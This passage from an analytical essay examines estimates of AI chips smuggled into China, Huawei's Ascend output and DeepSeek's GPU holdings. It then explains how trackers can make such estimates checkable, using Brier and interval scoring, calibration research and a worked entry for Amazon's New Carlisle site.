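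The analysts then adjusted the total in both directions. They lowered it because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. They treated the value of the Supermicro servers that got there as anything from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and the number of Megaspeed chips as anything from zero to 50,000. They also assumed that reporting in general was about 80% accurate. Then they raised the total to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version with middle values goes like this:

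(106,000 Supermicro + 55,000 Megaspeed + 30,000 others) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The 0.25 is the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered, and it affects the estimate more than any other input. At 10% the estimate would be about 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000. Epoch AI based its median partly on research into other crimes, where investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The report's main text gives a range of 10–80% for this rate, but a footnote gives 10–60%.

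For the resale route, the analysts multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 they used 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller give 120,000 chips. The analysts then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find.

The combined interval is narrower than either route's because the analysts averaged random draws from the two. Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent, and the two routes' errors are partly linked. Five of the cases appear in the evidence for both routes, and Epoch AI says that some of the other chips probably do too. If an analyst treated the routes as competing estimates and gave each roughly equal weight, the 90% interval would run from about 190,000 to 1.9 million.

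Evidence since April could lower or raise the estimate. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, though it didn't say how many it found there. Taking Megaspeed out of the rough sum lowers it from 610,000 to about 435,000. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, based on two people who know her. That is more chips than in the twelve listed cases combined, and nobody outside knows how much those shipments overlap with the listed cases.

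### What the quoters kept

An earlier estimate, which has had more time to be quoted, comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS modelled small orders through shell companies and large ones through front companies posing as cloud providers. It warned readers to treat the result as a range of possible outcomes, not a count of confirmed cases.

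| Who repeated a figure | Range | Unit | Source and "estimate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A congressional letter, after December 2025 | Kept | Kept (chips) | Both kept |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | Kept | Changed from chips to H100e | Both kept |
| A research centre's newsletter, October 2026 | Dropped | Unclear | "One estimate", with no source |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | "More than" became "up to" | Changed from gigawatts to chips | Both kept ("analysts claim") |

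The letter published by Rep. Amo's office quoted the estimate best. It gave the CNAS range, called it an estimate and left out the median. CNAS had put the range before the median, which may have helped. But the letter also repeated CNAS's vague upper limit, "several hundred thousand". The model's 90% interval ran to nearly 800,000, which few readers would guess from those words.

ChinaTalk needed a 2024 figure to add to its own for 2025, so it took CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips and counted each chip as one H100-equivalent (H100e), reasoning that smugglers would mostly want H100s and H200s. CNAS had assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, each worth about 0.3 H100e. Epoch AI converts the same median to 103,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is more than a third higher. ChinaTalk's total for both years was 452,000 H100e, with a range from 193,500 to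 about 1.3 million.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that, by "one estimate", smugglers had moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, which would be only about 378,000 physical chips, or Epoch AI's count of 466,000 physical chips. Readers can't tell because the newsletter doesn't name a source for the figure.

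Further down, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the centre, who explains the uncertainty well and compares smuggling to an iceberg. But he also says the known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI calls its sum of allegations "neither a ceiling nor a floor", since most are unproven and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* covered a separate estimate by SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. The headline changed this to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, turning a minimum in gigawatts into a maximum number of chips. The conversion is also doubtful because it implies 1,000 watts per chip, while an H100 needs about 1,450 watts including its share of other equipment, and a GB200-generation chip needs about 2,090. At those rates, 1.5 GW would power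 between 720,000 and 1 million chips.

People can quote different figures even from a single court document. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Supermicro defendants had allegedly conspired to export about $510 million of servers to China. ChinaTalk described a plot to sell $2.6 billion of chips to China. Both accounts are compatible with the indictment, in which prosecutors allege sales of about $2.5 billion to the front company but state explicitly only that $510 million of servers went on to China, in April and May 2025.

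Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's AI compute but about a third of China's. The same amount can look small or large depending on the total it is compared with, so a quoted percentage needs to include what it is a percentage of.

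### One guess, several sources

Circular reporting happens when a claim from one source reaches an analyst by several paths and so appears to come from several sources. The reviewers of the Belgrade coordinates were misled by one form of it. Smuggling estimates are vulnerable to it because few people have seen smuggling first-hand.

In August 2024 The Information reported on Chinese chip brokers, one of whom had arranged a $120 million order. CNAS used that order as evidence, and Epoch AI includes it in its list of twelve cases. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cited The Information's interviews with eight smuggling networks, although he also had his own industry sources. ChinaTalk built its total on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI took its number of sellers and their sales from CNAS. An official who read all four analyses might think that four teams had independently reached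 the same finding.

Epoch AI openly credits CNAS for the approach and thanks authors of both earlier estimates for their comments. It also notes that its median lies well within the other two ranges, and their medians within its own. This agreement is weak support, because a wrong assumption about the number of sellers would have moved all three estimates.

Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can make an analyst overconfident. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is smuggling, then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the company is smuggling as if it isn't. The chance rises to 43%. Two more independent reports of the same quality would raise it to 87%, but if they only repeat the first report, it should stay at 43%.

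Databases can create a less obvious form of circular confirmation. On 30 April 2026, the day after publishing its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI added estimates of smuggled chips to its data on chip owners. Anyone who now checks the smuggling report against the ownership data will find that they match because both use the same estimate.

A different kind of evidence adds more than another estimate of the same kind. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap doesn't depend on what brokers told reporters, though differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of it.

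ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute supply, including rented chips, in two ways as a cross-check. One author added up the chips, another worked backwards from the compute Chinese AI models need, and they compared results only after finishing. Both got about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk still claimed confidence only to within a factor of ten, which is sensible given that its 90% interval for the supply count was 1.8 to 4.8 million.

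### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In November 2024 an analyst at SemiAnalysis posted that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and two weaker models designed for sale in China, the H800 and H20. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it couldn't talk about because of export controls. About a week later, SemiAnalysis wrote that its figure did not mean 50,000 H100s, contrary to what some people had claimed.

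| Chip | Number, by SemiAnalysis's account | H100e | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H800 | About 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 | |

Dropping one word from the estimate roughly doubled the compute it implied. It also changed the accusation, because 50,000 H100s would have meant smuggling on a huge scale, while the breakdown suggests at most about 10,000 banned chips. Wang's figure may have come from the same estimate, so the two claims shouldn't count as two sources.

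No public count has since settled how many chips DeepSeek has. DeepSeek has disclosed training runs on 2,048 H800s and on 512, but a company can own far more chips than it uses in one run. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was buying chips long before the export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer spent about $180 million on two data centres, at a time when only four other Chinese companies had as many chips. A large stock of mixed chips is therefore plausible, but there is still no public evidence for the claim of 50,000 H100s.

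Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in Chinese models. These signs are evidence of which chips the developers used, but not of how many there were or whether they were in China.

### Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Analysts were already using higher figures. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited press figures of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips made in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for the 910B and 910C together. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's maximum.

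The later figure is also an estimate, but physical evidence helps to explain the gap. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts and used up much of the stock in 2025. An official counting only what China could make alone could therefore have given a much lower number in good faith. People who quoted the 200,000 as Huawei's total output, or as the compute that Chinese companies would gain, needed to know whether it included chips made with foreign parts.

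The unit also matters. On ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B counts as about 0.34 H100e and a 910C as about 0.77, so 800,000 Ascend chips could be anything from 270,000 to 610,000 H100e. A 910C contains two large processor dies, so counting dies gives twice the number that counting chips does.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 and notes that this closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. But half of the estimate, 750,000 chips of one model, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so the match is partly between Huawei's plans and its expectations.

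### The case for publishing less

Publishing an estimate can also prompt owners to remove the evidence behind it. Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems in its dataset of GPU clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It began doing this to protect its sources and give owners less reason to remove information, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

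Outsiders can't check the entries that lack a source, and only 286 of the 482 records list one. Almost the same number list an owner, a user and a chip type. Epoch AI doesn't say which records lack these fields, but the similar counts suggest that it removed the fields from one group, probably the Chinese clusters.

Withholding evidence makes most sense where the owner could delete it, such as a tender document or a university web page. It makes less sense for a building that satellites can photograph, and Epoch AI names Huawei's campuses in its data centre database. Smugglers who learn that analysts compare Malaysian and Chinese customs records can also change what they declare.

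Without public estimates, though, policymakers would have to rely largely on companies with money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. In December 2026 he admitted under oath that it had happened, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Two days later he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

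Jensen Huang still gave no number. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire writes that the most important purpose of the hearings was to find out how many chips went to China, and that Huang "could not, or would not" help. Banks and Warren had concluded from the Supermicro case in March that officials could no longer base export licences on assurances from executives with a financial stake. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible number, judgements about whether the controls work can only be "hunches".

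The argument for publishing is stronger, as long as the range is published with the number, because a wide range is often enough for a decision. If better enforcement is worth paying for at 290,000 smuggled H100e, the decision doesn't depend on whether the true number is 660,000 or 1.6 million. Some arguments don't require the total. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million a year that the Bureau of Industry and Security spent on enforcing export controls. But "most of China's AI compute is smuggled" is true only near the top of Epoch AI's range, and an official who wants to say it should have to acknowledge that.

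### Sentences that survive being cut

Epoch AI's smuggling report opens with the range, the unit and the word "estimate", and gives the median in the next sentence. Epoch AI's index page, *Geopolitics of AI*, keeps that order. The second sentence is easier to misuse because it says that the median "would be roughly a third of China's total compute" without giving a range for that share. By Epoch AI's figures, China got about 1.2 million H100e by legal purchase or from its own factories, so the smuggled share ranges from about 19% to 57%.

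Experiments on readers support putting the numerical range in the same sentence as the estimate, and a journalist who copies that sentence will also copy the range. The unit, the date and the word "estimate" belong in that sentence for the same reason.

| Claim as people repeat it | Wording that would survive better |
|---|---|
| "Over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China" | "Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 210,000 and 1.1 million AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025" |
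| "A third of China's AI compute is smuggled" | "Smuggled chips make up somewhere between a fifth and just over half of China's AI compute, Epoch AI estimates" |
| "DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s" | "SemiAnalysis believes that DeepSeek has about 10,000 H100s and 40,000 weaker Nvidia chips" |
| "Huawei can make 200,000 AI chips a year" | "Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, many of them with foreign parts" |

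The first row omits the median. If there is room for the median, it should follow the range in the same sentence, because an editor who needs a short headline will use a lone number whenever one is available.

An analyst can also choose a claim that stays true when shortened. If an editor drops "consistent with" from Juniewicz's title, it becomes a flat statement that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. The claim "China recorded $3.2 billion more in servers from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending" has no qualifier that an editor could drop.

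## How can an estimate be written so that it can be checked later?

If an analyst publishes a probability or a range, readers can compare it with the facts when they come out. SpaceX's prospectus allowed such a comparison for Colossus 2, and in October 2026 Anthropic's allowed one for a smaller claim. Epoch AI had cited a report that Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. The prospectus put the cost at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic spent about 7% less than the report had suggested, unless the two figures cover different costs.

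We can learn little about whether to trust an analyst's next estimate by checking just one past estimate. We need a record of many claims, each precise enough to score.

### Scoring yes-or-no claims

To measure calibration, a reviewer groups an analyst's claims by their stated probability and counts how many in each group turned out to be true. If the analyst assigned a 75% probability to each of 20 attributions, about 15 of them should be right.

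The table compares four invented analysts who judged the same 20 claims, 15 of which were true.

| Stated probabilities | What proved true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten claims, 60% on the other ten | 9 of the first ten, 6 of the other ten | 0.165 |
| 75% on all 20 | 15 | 0.188 |
| 95% on all 20 | 15 | 0.228 |
| 50% on all 20 | 15 | 0.250 |

The analysts in the top two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the one in the top row scores better because that analyst could tell the stronger claims from the weaker ones, an ability psychologists call discrimination. The analyst who wrote 95% knew as much as the one who wrote 75% but scored worse because of overconfidence. Someone who believes 75% can't expect a better score by writing any other number, so the Brier score rewards honesty. Anyone can score 0.25 by writing 50% every time, so readers should ignore an analyst who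 does worse than that over many claims.

### Scoring ranges

For a 90% interval, reviewers can use the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2007) describe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*:

Interval score = width of the interval + 20 × the distance by which the true value falls outside it

A lower score is again better. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 0.84 to 1.72 million H100e. Suppose a bolder analyst had given a range of 1.1 to 1.3 million, and Anthropic later revealed that the true value was 1.5 million.

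| Interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84–1.72 million | 0.88 million | 0 | 0.88 million |
| 1.1–1.3 million | 0.2 million | 20 × 0.2 million = 4 million | 4.2 million |

If the true value had been 1.2 million, the bolder analyst would have had the better score, 0.2 million against 0.88 million. Analysts can't lower their expected scores by always giving huge ranges, because the score always includes the width of the range.

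With a multiplier of 20, analysts should get the best score on average by giving a 90% range. Raising the top of a range by 10,000 H100e always adds 10,000 to the score, but it also subtracts 200,000 whenever the true value is above the new top. The change therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of a higher value is more than one in 20. An analyst who applies this rule at both ends will leave a 5% chance on each side of the range.

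If scores are in H100e, the largest sites dominate the average. A 10% error at Colossus 2 is almost 150,000 H100e, nearly twice the whole estimate for Huawei's campus in Horinger. Reviewers can take logarithms of all the values before scoring them, so that a 10% error counts the same at every site. On that scale, the two ranges for Anthropic score 0.72 and 3.03.

### How well do experts do?

Some of the best evidence on professional analysts comes from the Canadian intelligence unit where Alan Barnes introduced numerical probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts with what happened. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. Most of their miscalibration was underconfidence, meaning they expressed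 more doubt than their record justified. They were especially underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy. Even so, they seldom gave a probability between 40% and 60%. Recalibrating the forecasts removed much of the underconfidence.

People do much worse when they have to give a range. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, note that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students for ranges about the technology industry and about the students' university. The professionals' ranges for their own industry were closer to the truth than the students' ranges but also narrower, so the professionals missed about as often as the students.

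Financial executives have a similar record. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examines more than 13,300 of their forecasts of stock market returns, collected over ten years. Actual returns fell within the executives' 80% intervals only 36% of the time.

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers than when they gave a range. This may partly explain why the Canadian analysts did so well, although they also had access to secret intelligence and wrote forecasts for a living. If the pattern holds for people who track data centres, their probabilities for who owns or uses a data centre will be more reliable than their ranges for how many chips it holds.

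Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) derives its ranges from models, but analysts choose the range for each uncertain input, and Epoch AI acknowledges "some guesswork" in doing so. If people make every input range too narrow, the model's range will be too narrow as well. The range for Anthropic may still be about right, but nobody can tell until there are facts to compare it with.

#### What improves a range

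The way someone asks for a range makes a large difference to how overconfident the answer is. Soll and Klayman's volunteers were less overconfident when they judged the low and high ends separately, and even less so when they also gave a middle estimate. An analyst estimating a chip count could first choose a number that they think the true count has only a 5% chance of being below, and then consider the top of the range.

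Another method is to give the analyst a range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that this nearly eliminated the overconfidence people showed when they produced ranges themselves. A colleague who hasn't seen the analyst's confidence level can ask how likely the true count is to lie between 300,000 and 540,000. If the analyst answers 70%, the range is too narrow to publish as a 90% interval.

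Feedback also helps, but not enough by itself. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked volunteers for 98% intervals, which should miss the true value only 2% of the time. After seeing how often their intervals had missed, the volunteers missed a little over half as often as before, but still about ten times too often.

An analyst with a record of past estimates can correct the width of new ranges more directly. If past errors followed a bell curve and the analyst's 90% intervals contained the true value only half the time, the intervals should have been about 2.4 times as wide. Soll and Klayman similarly found that some of their volunteers' ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Widening the range of 1.1 to 1.3 million by a factor of 2.4 gives about 0.96 to 1.44 million. That still misses a true value of 1.5 million, but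 the score improves from 4.2 million to 1.6 million.

### A full entry for New Carlisle

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it supplies to Anthropic, is a good worked example because Amazon has confirmed only part of the chip count. Epoch AI estimated that the site held about 700,000 Amazon-designed Trainium2 AI chips at the end of 2025. Each counts as about 0.66 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the estimated total was about 470,000 H100e.

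Epoch AI concluded that the roughly 500,000 chips Amazon confirmed in October 2025 were in Buildings 1–7. It had only satellite images for Buildings 8–11, but counted all four as running by 23 December because their roofs had been on for months and the backup generators looked complete. This inference added 171,000 H100e, more than a third of the total.

The same kind of inference had doubled the estimate for Abilene. A reasonable estimate of the chance that Buildings 8–11 were running by 31 December is therefore about 75%, though another analyst might say 60% or 85%. If they were, the site had about 720,000 chips, give or take 16%. If they weren't, it had about 480,000, give or take 8%. The 480,000 figure is between Amazon's 500,000 and the 457,000 implied by Epoch AI's power estimate for the first seven buildings. Combining the two cases gives a median of about 690,000 chips.

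All the estimates in the entry below are for 31 December 2025.

| Line | Estimate | Main evidence | Strength of evidence | Date of latest evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | 97% that Amazon owned at least 95% of the chips | Amazon designed the chips and announced that it was running them | High | October 2025 | A filing or loan document that names the owner |
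| User | 96% that Anthropic used more than half of the running chips; 80% that it used all of them | Reports when the site opened that all the chips served Claude | Moderate | October 2025, for Buildings 1–7 only | Contract terms in a filing by either company |
| Count | 690,000 Trainium2 chips (90% interval 460,000–820,000), or 450,000 H100e (300,000–540,000) | Amazon's count for seven buildings; satellite images of four more | Moderate | 23 December 2025 | A dated count from Amazon for this site |
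| Date | 75% that Buildings 8–11 were running by 31 December | Roofs on since May; generators that looked complete | Low | 23 December 2025 | Amazon's start date for those buildings, or records of their electrical load |

Judging the strength of the evidence is separate from judging the probability, for the same reasons that American intelligence agencies separate confidence from likelihood.

The probability for the **chip owner** is slightly below 100% because outside investors sometimes own hardware that a technology company runs. Epoch AI attributes all Trainium chips to Amazon without investigating who owns each batch. It also attributes all TPUs to Google, but plans to revisit that assumption because the chip designer Broadcom intends to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. If Trainium chips were sold that way, attributing them to Amazon would be wrong for new chips but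 still right for old ones, so this line needs a date too.

The evidence about the **user** is weaker than it looks. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* reported that Amazon had dedicated all of the "nearly 500,000" chips to Claude. The news site OODA Loop carried a report that Amazon built the complex exclusively for Anthropic's models, and put the number of chips at more than 500,000. Both reports appeared when Amazon opened the site and probably derive from what the company told journalists, so they are closer to one source than two. They also can't show who was using Buildings 8–11 two months later.

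The chip and power figures aren't independent, so they count as one line of evidence and can't confirm each other. Epoch AI assumes that each Trainium2 chip needs about 871 watts of IT power, and 626 MW divided by 871 watts is about 719,000 chips.

Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026, which sets an independent limit on the site's count. The site's 690,000 would be about half. Amazon's Mississippi site probably held another 300,000, leaving about 400,000 for Amazon's other customers and its own work. That remainder is plausible, and the total makes a count far above 820,000 unlikely.

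#### Near misses

The last column also has to exclude announcements that look like confirmation. Amazon describes Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, as "spread across multiple data centers in the United States", so a total for the project would not settle the count for Indiana.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, but didn't say how many were at each site. That total is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that New Carlisle had about 1.04 million chips (910 MW) in late March. If only the first seven buildings had been running, New Carlisle and Mississippi together would have held about 800,000 chips, and Anthropic would have needed many more from elsewhere. The announcement makes it more likely that Amazon had started more buildings by April, but it is weak evidence about how many were running in December.

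#### Scoring the entry

If Amazon disclosed that the site had 780,000 chips on 31 December, the count estimate would score 360,000, the width of its interval. A tighter range of 690,000–750,000 would score 660,000 (60,000 for its width and 600,000 for missing by 30,000). That many chips would not have fitted in the first seven buildings, so the disclosure would also settle the date line, with a Brier score of 0.0625. Epoch AI gives no range for this site, so a reviewer could measure only how far its estimate of 700,000 was from the disclosed count.

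A disclosure about a later date should not change the December entry. The analyst should add a new line with the new date and keep the old line, because readers can't check an estimate that has been overwritten. Dates matter for contract values too. Reuters reported that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was worth up to $84.5 billion, and Forlini later found a figure of up to $120.5 billion in the prospectus. The later figure covers a series of deals that the companies signed between May and October 2026, so both figures may have been right when they appeared.

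### Corrections and dependencies

In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error involving Oracle's chips that had added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to its world total. With the old total, Google's share of the world's AI compute would have come out at about 24% instead of 25%.

The error was small, but uncertainty intervals do not account for subtraction mistakes. Without the log entry, someone comparing old and new copies of the data might also have concluded that a million H100e had gone out of service.

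Epoch AI corrected three estimates that month, for different reasons.

| Estimate | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| World total of AI chips | Down by about 5% | Analysts subtracted one owner's chips incorrectly |
| Meta's Prometheus site, when complete | Down by 17%, from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e | Analysts had included the wrong buildings |
| Power running at Abilene | Down by half, from 0.6 to 0.3 GW | Analysts had assumed that finished buildings were running |

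The causes of errors are more useful than their sizes, because each cause can help identify other estimates that might need correcting. For instance, the mistake at Abilene is a reason to doubt the December figure for New Carlisle, but a wrong subtraction for Oracle has no bearing on that site.

A log can also reveal bias. If an organisation's estimates aren't biased, corrections should raise them about as often as they lower them. All three of these corrections lowered an estimate, but that would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of bias. If 15 of the next 20 corrections were also downward, the analysts would have good reason to lower their other estimates before anyone corrected them. In another log, Epoch AI reported upward changes, with an updated model raising the estimated number of Google's TPUs by 5.28% and the total cost by 2.73%.

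Analysts don't log every change to an estimate. In October 2026 Epoch AI added Buildings 17 and 18 to the running total at New Carlisle, which together have 127 MW and 132,000 H100e. That is about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 750 for the earlier buildings, and it matches the figure for Buildings 19–32, where the analysts assume Amazon will install Trainium3, its newer chip. They have therefore probably assumed Trainium3 in Buildings 17 and 18 too, but the summary at the top of the entry still lists Trainium2 as the only chip. A reader can't tell whether the summary is out of date or the calculation is wrong.

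#### Which estimates rely on which

Epoch AI notes that its datasets on chip owners and data centres partly depend on each other. This affects Amazon as well as xAI, because Epoch estimates Amazon's holdings partly from its data centres. Epoch's analysts leave out the circular parts when they study a site, but an outsider who downloads both datasets may not. If that person checked New Carlisle against Amazon's holdings, any agreement would be partly automatic.

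Epoch AI also used the New Carlisle site's power to estimate what share of Anthropic's compute is Trainium2, with a median of 52%. If Buildings 8–11 weren't running, the site's power was 398 MW instead of 626 MW, and the Trainium2 share should fall by about 16 percentage points. Anthropic's total would then rise, because the other chips do more work per watt and the total power stays the same, but only by about 50,000 H100e, or 4%, according to Epoch AI's own sensitivity test.

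A tracker could record this in two lines below the entry:

"This estimate relies on Amazon's count of October 2025, our estimate of 871 watts per Trainium2 chip, and satellite images of Buildings 8–11. We use it in our estimates of Amazon's chip holdings and Anthropic's compute. Our estimate of Anthropic's compute would rise by about 4% if Buildings 8–11 were not running."

When someone corrects the site, these lines show which other figures need another look. They also tell readers which agreements between datasets to discount.

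Comparing two datasets can reveal arithmetic mistakes even when one is derived from the other. Epoch AI derived its figures for chip owners from its figures for chip sales, so the two totals should match, and a gap between them shows that something went wrong. The April correction made them match again. But if the sales estimate were 20% too high, both totals would be 20% too high and would still match.

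### If companies never confirm the facts

Many entries may never be confirmed or refuted, because the companies that run these sites seldom publish exact figures. Epoch AI, for example, has learned the true cooling capacity at only two sites, and most owners have no reason to disclose which buildings were running in a particular week.

A few confirmed facts are enough to detect serious overconfidence. An analyst whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time has a 93% chance of being right on at least eight of ten estimates. If the intervals contain the truth only half the time, as in the experiments, that chance is about 5%. Ten confirmed counts would usually be enough to tell these two analysts apart. It would take more than a hundred to reliably distinguish intervals that are right 90% of the time from those that are right 80% of the time, and more still if the same cooling model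 caused errors at many sites.

Analysts can also create their own tests. One analyst can estimate a site's power from satellite images without seeing its permit, and a colleague who has read the permit can then check the estimate. This is a stricter test than comparing a model with the reference values analysts used to tune it. Another test is to predict a likely announcement, for example by writing "We think there is a 70% chance that the next count Amazon publishes for New Carlisle will exceed 900,000 chips." If Amazon publishes nothing within a year, the analysts record the prediction as unsettled.

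The facts that companies confirm won't be a random sample. Amazon published a count when it opened New Carlisle, and Anthropic announced its Trainium2 total after it had passed a million. A company whose site is half empty is less likely to say so. If analysts scored only the claims that companies later confirmed, their record would mostly cover sites that went well. Analysts can partly correct for this by choosing the claims in advance, such as those about the ten largest sites every January, and publishing how many remain unsettled along with the scores for the rest. They should also avoid scoring old estimates against their own newer ones, because an assumption shared by both will make the score look better than it should.

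Filings are the best source of confirmed facts, but they usually report dollar amounts instead of chip counts. Anthropic's future compute commitments total between $542 billion and $567 billion, according to Forlini. Analysts can use that total to check an estimate of the company's spending, but not an estimate of the number of chips in one Indiana building. Analysts who want to check their work against filings should therefore publish some estimates in dollars.

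### The cost of detailed entries

Detailed entries take time that analysts could spend finding new sites. Full entries for all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would need about 400 lines in total. At ten minutes a line, that is roughly 66 hours, and every line needs updating when new evidence appears. Most of the extra work is choosing a probability and writing down what would settle each claim, since analysts already have to decide who owns a site and when it started.

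Trackers don't need to describe every site in the same detail. The five largest sites account for about 28% of the IT power in the database, so full entries for the ten largest would cover a good share of the compute that readers ask about. Disputed sites should get full entries next, even if they are small.

For the rest, one line is enough if it contains a probability, a date and a test. For example, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* labels Anthropic a "speculative" user of Amazon's Mississippi site, while Epoch AI's documentation calls it likely that Anthropic is the only user. Readers can't score "speculative" or "likely", or tell which is the current view. An analyst could replace both with, "We think there is a 65% chance that Anthropic used most of the chips at Amazon's Mississippi site in July 2026. A statement from either company naming the site's main user would settle it."
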